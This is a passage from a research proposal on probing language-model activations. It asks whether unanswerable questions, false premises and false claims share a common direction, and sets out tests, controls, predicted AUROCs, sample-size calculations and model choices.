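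4. Train a pooled probe on all three conditions and compare its score on each with the score expected if the directions were unrelated. By the pooled-probe formula, that score is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(A)/\sqrt{3})$, where $A$ is the dedicated probe's AUROC. If $A$ is 0.95, the expected score is 0.83. The researchers should also set one threshold that flags 5% of normal prompts, and report how many cases of each condition it catches.
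5. Train a probe with three outputs on prompts that have no condition or one, then test it on prompts with two or three. This shows whether the probe can name the conditions, and whether their effects on the activation add up.
6. Erase the information about one condition, then train new probes for the other two.

Dedicated probes shouldn't share normal training prompts. A difference of means subtracts the normal average from the condition's average, so if two probes use the same normal prompts, any error in the normal average enters both directions. Even two directions consisting only of noise would then have an expected cosine of about 0.5. Using normal prompts from different families for each probe avoids this.

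Tests 3 and 4 are most informative together. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that probes for a model's upcoming answer worked when trained on several prompt formats together, but did worse on a format left out of training. It concludes that the information is present under every format but lies in different directions. With three different conditions, the same pattern could also mean that the conditions have nothing in common, since a probe trained on all of them together can work even when their directions are unrelated.

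The researchers should check that erasure worked. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The researchers should therefore keep removing information until a new probe performs at chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. They should use all eight prompts, because across the full set each condition is equally common whether or not the others are present. Erasing one label then won't remove another merely because the two tend to occur together.

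### What each view predicts

The numbers in the table come from the geometric model in the earlier sections. They assume that dedicated probes have an AUROC of 0.98, and that the cosine between conditions is 0.9 for a shared direction, 0 for separate directions and 0.3 for a mixture of general and specific directions. The model gives no numbers for the view that probes detect a correlate, so the last column describes the expected pattern instead.

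| Test | One shared direction | Separate directions | General and specific | A shared correlate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dedicated probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | High, but near 0.50 among prompts with the same level of the correlate |
| 2. Transfer to another condition | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.74 | High if the correlate accompanies both |
| 3. Train on two, test on the third | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.79 | High if the correlate accompanies all three |
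| 4. Pooled probe, each condition | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.94 | High, with the same misses as the dedicated probes |
| 5. Telling two conditions apart | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | Poor if the correlate is equally strong in both |
| 6. New probe after erasing another condition | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Large drop |

Tests 2 and 3 are best at distinguishing separate directions from partly shared ones. Tests 5 and 6 can hardly make that distinction, but they are more useful for telling partial sharing from almost complete sharing.

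The following results would refute each view:

- One shared direction: a probe for one condition does no better than chance on another, although both dedicated probes work well. Near-perfect detection of the other conditions after erasure would also count against it.
- Separate directions: all six transfer scores are clearly above chance under new instructions, and the controls described next don't explain them.
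- General and specific directions: either all six transfer scores are at chance, which leaves no evidence of a general direction, or erasing one condition makes the others undetectable, which leaves none of specific directions. This view is the hardest to refute because it allows almost any cosine between 0 and 1.
- A correlate: the probe stays accurate when the researchers compare only prompts with the same level of that correlate. This rules out only the correlates they measured.

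The six transfer scores might also be high for some pairs of conditions and low for others. For example, false premises and false claims could share a direction that doesn't represent missing answers. That would refute the claim that all three share a single direction, but it would fit Ying and colleagues' idea of directions that cover some domains and not others.

The researchers should fix their cut-offs before they see any results. Kamiński and colleagues saved each decision rule in their code's version history before running the analysis. They acknowledge that this record proves the order of events but isn't independent, so registering the rules with an outside body would give stronger evidence.

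### Controls

The first control is to compare the probe's transfer score with the scores of random directions. Yen tested random directions on a contrast between two kinds of claim and found that 95% of them had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. A transfer score of 0.75 would be unremarkable by that standard, even with many test cases.

Random directions can do this well when most of the variation in the activations lies in a few dimensions. With $\delta = 3$ and ten dimensions of equal variance, the geometric model gives almost exactly Yen's range. With 100 dimensions, the range narrows to about 0.34 to 0.66. The researchers should therefore rescale the activations to even out the noise before comparing directions. They should also report the scores of random directions and of probes trained on shuffled labels. Noël also recommends scoring directions unrelated to the property. One could come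 from a harmless difference between prompts, such as whether the instructions call the passage an article or a report.

The other controls test whether something simpler than the conditions explains the probe's success.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Wording | Train classifiers on word counts, prompt length and the number of repeated words |
| Output confidence | Train a classifier on the probability and entropy of the model's reply |
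| Direct questioning | Ask the model about each condition in a separate prompt, and measure the gap between "yes" and "no" |
| Rare entities | Use common names in half the families and unusual ones in the other half |
| Difficulty | Vary the length of the passage, and record whether the model answers the normal question correctly |
| Abstention | Record whether each reply declines or challenges the question, and compare prompts with the same kind of reply |

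These baselines need the same data splits as the probe, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which also tests a text-only classifier and shuffled labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues for pairing shuffled labels with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. Shuffled labels show how much a probe can fit by chance, but not whether the wording alone predicts the real labels.

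Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that simple features of the input achieve, and the ceiling is the best possible score given the whole input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For example, Wagner's best probe for false premises in Llama had an AUROC of 0.74, and word counts had 0.59. If perfect detection were possible, the probe would have closed 37% of the gap between word counts and a perfect score of 1. Some labels in CREPE are debatable, so the highest achievable score is probably below 1, and the probe's share of the gap is probably above 37%. In the matched families, the passage and question fully determine the label, so the highest achievable score is 1. Word counts should score 0.5 there,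 and if they score higher, the families contain a mistake.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes two further controls for wording that would suit this study. One leaves every example containing a particular word out of training and tests the probe on those examples. The other tests the probe on paraphrases.

The experiment needs to control for abstention, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models' "I don't know" replies correlated strongly with the score of a probe for answer correctness. The most useful prompts are therefore those that the model answers as if nothing were wrong. If the probe still separates the prompts that have a condition from those that don't, it can't be detecting an upcoming abstention.

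For output confidence and direct questioning, the researchers should also combine the baseline with the probe, to see whether the probe adds anything.

### How many cases

A standard formula gives the standard error of an AUROC $A$ measured on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative cases:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_0-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_0 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

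For an AUROC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_0$ is 0.643 and $A^2$ is 0.5625. With 500 cases in each class,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1875 + 499 \times (0.0375 + 0.0804)}{250{,}000}} \approx 0.015$$

and with 120 in each class,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1875 + 119 \times (0.0375 + 0.0804)}{14{,}400}} \approx 0.031$$

The 95% interval is therefore about 0.72 to 0.78 with 500 cases and 0.69 to 0.81 with 120. If the dedicated probe has an AUROC of 0.95, the corresponding cosines are 0.35 to 0.47 with 500 cases and 0.30 to 0.54 with 120. These ranges do not account for error in the dedicated probe's score.

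The pooled test needs the larger sample of 500 cases per class. When the dedicated probes each score 0.95, the pooled probe should score 0.829 if the conditions are unrelated and 0.885 if their cosine is 0.3. That difference is more than four standard errors with 500 cases per class but only about two with 120, so a test with the smaller sample would fail to detect it nearly half the time.

The 500 test families give 500 cases for each row of the family table. Showing each family with two new sets of instructions doubles the number of test prompts but not the number of independent cases. Yen handled a similar problem by resampling whole groups of related examples when calculating intervals, and the same method works for families. The formula above assumes independent cases, but matched prompts tend to have similar scores, which makes comparisons between them more precise, so the formula is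 probably slightly cautious.

Comparing six transfer scores also raises the chance that at least one will look striking by luck. Widening each interval to 2.64 standard errors either side, or about 0.04 with 500 cases, keeps the overall risk of a false positive near 5%. The formula leaves out variation from training, so the researchers should also repeat the tests with probes trained on different samples of families.

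The full set has 96,000 prompts for each model (1,500 families of eight prompts, each combined with eight sets of instructions). Collecting activations takes only one pass through the model per prompt. The control for abstention also requires the model to write replies, but only for the test families.

### Which models

The experiment requires open-weight models from at least three families, since several earlier results differed between families. One family should include several sizes from the same generation, such as Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Kamiński and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen, but the larger model was also from a later generation, so they couldn't attribute any difference to size alone.

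The smallest models can show when the signals appear, but most of the evidence should come from models with at least 7 billion parameters, because Wagner's probes for correctness were weak in smaller ones. Wagner tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Kamiński and colleagues tested models with up to 31 billion, so models of 70 billion or more would extend the comparison.

The experiment should include both base and chat versions of at least two models, such as Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. In studies by Ying and colleagues and by Laubrock, training changed how directions related to each other. Comparing the base and chat versions would show whether this also happens for unanswerable questions, false premises and false claims.
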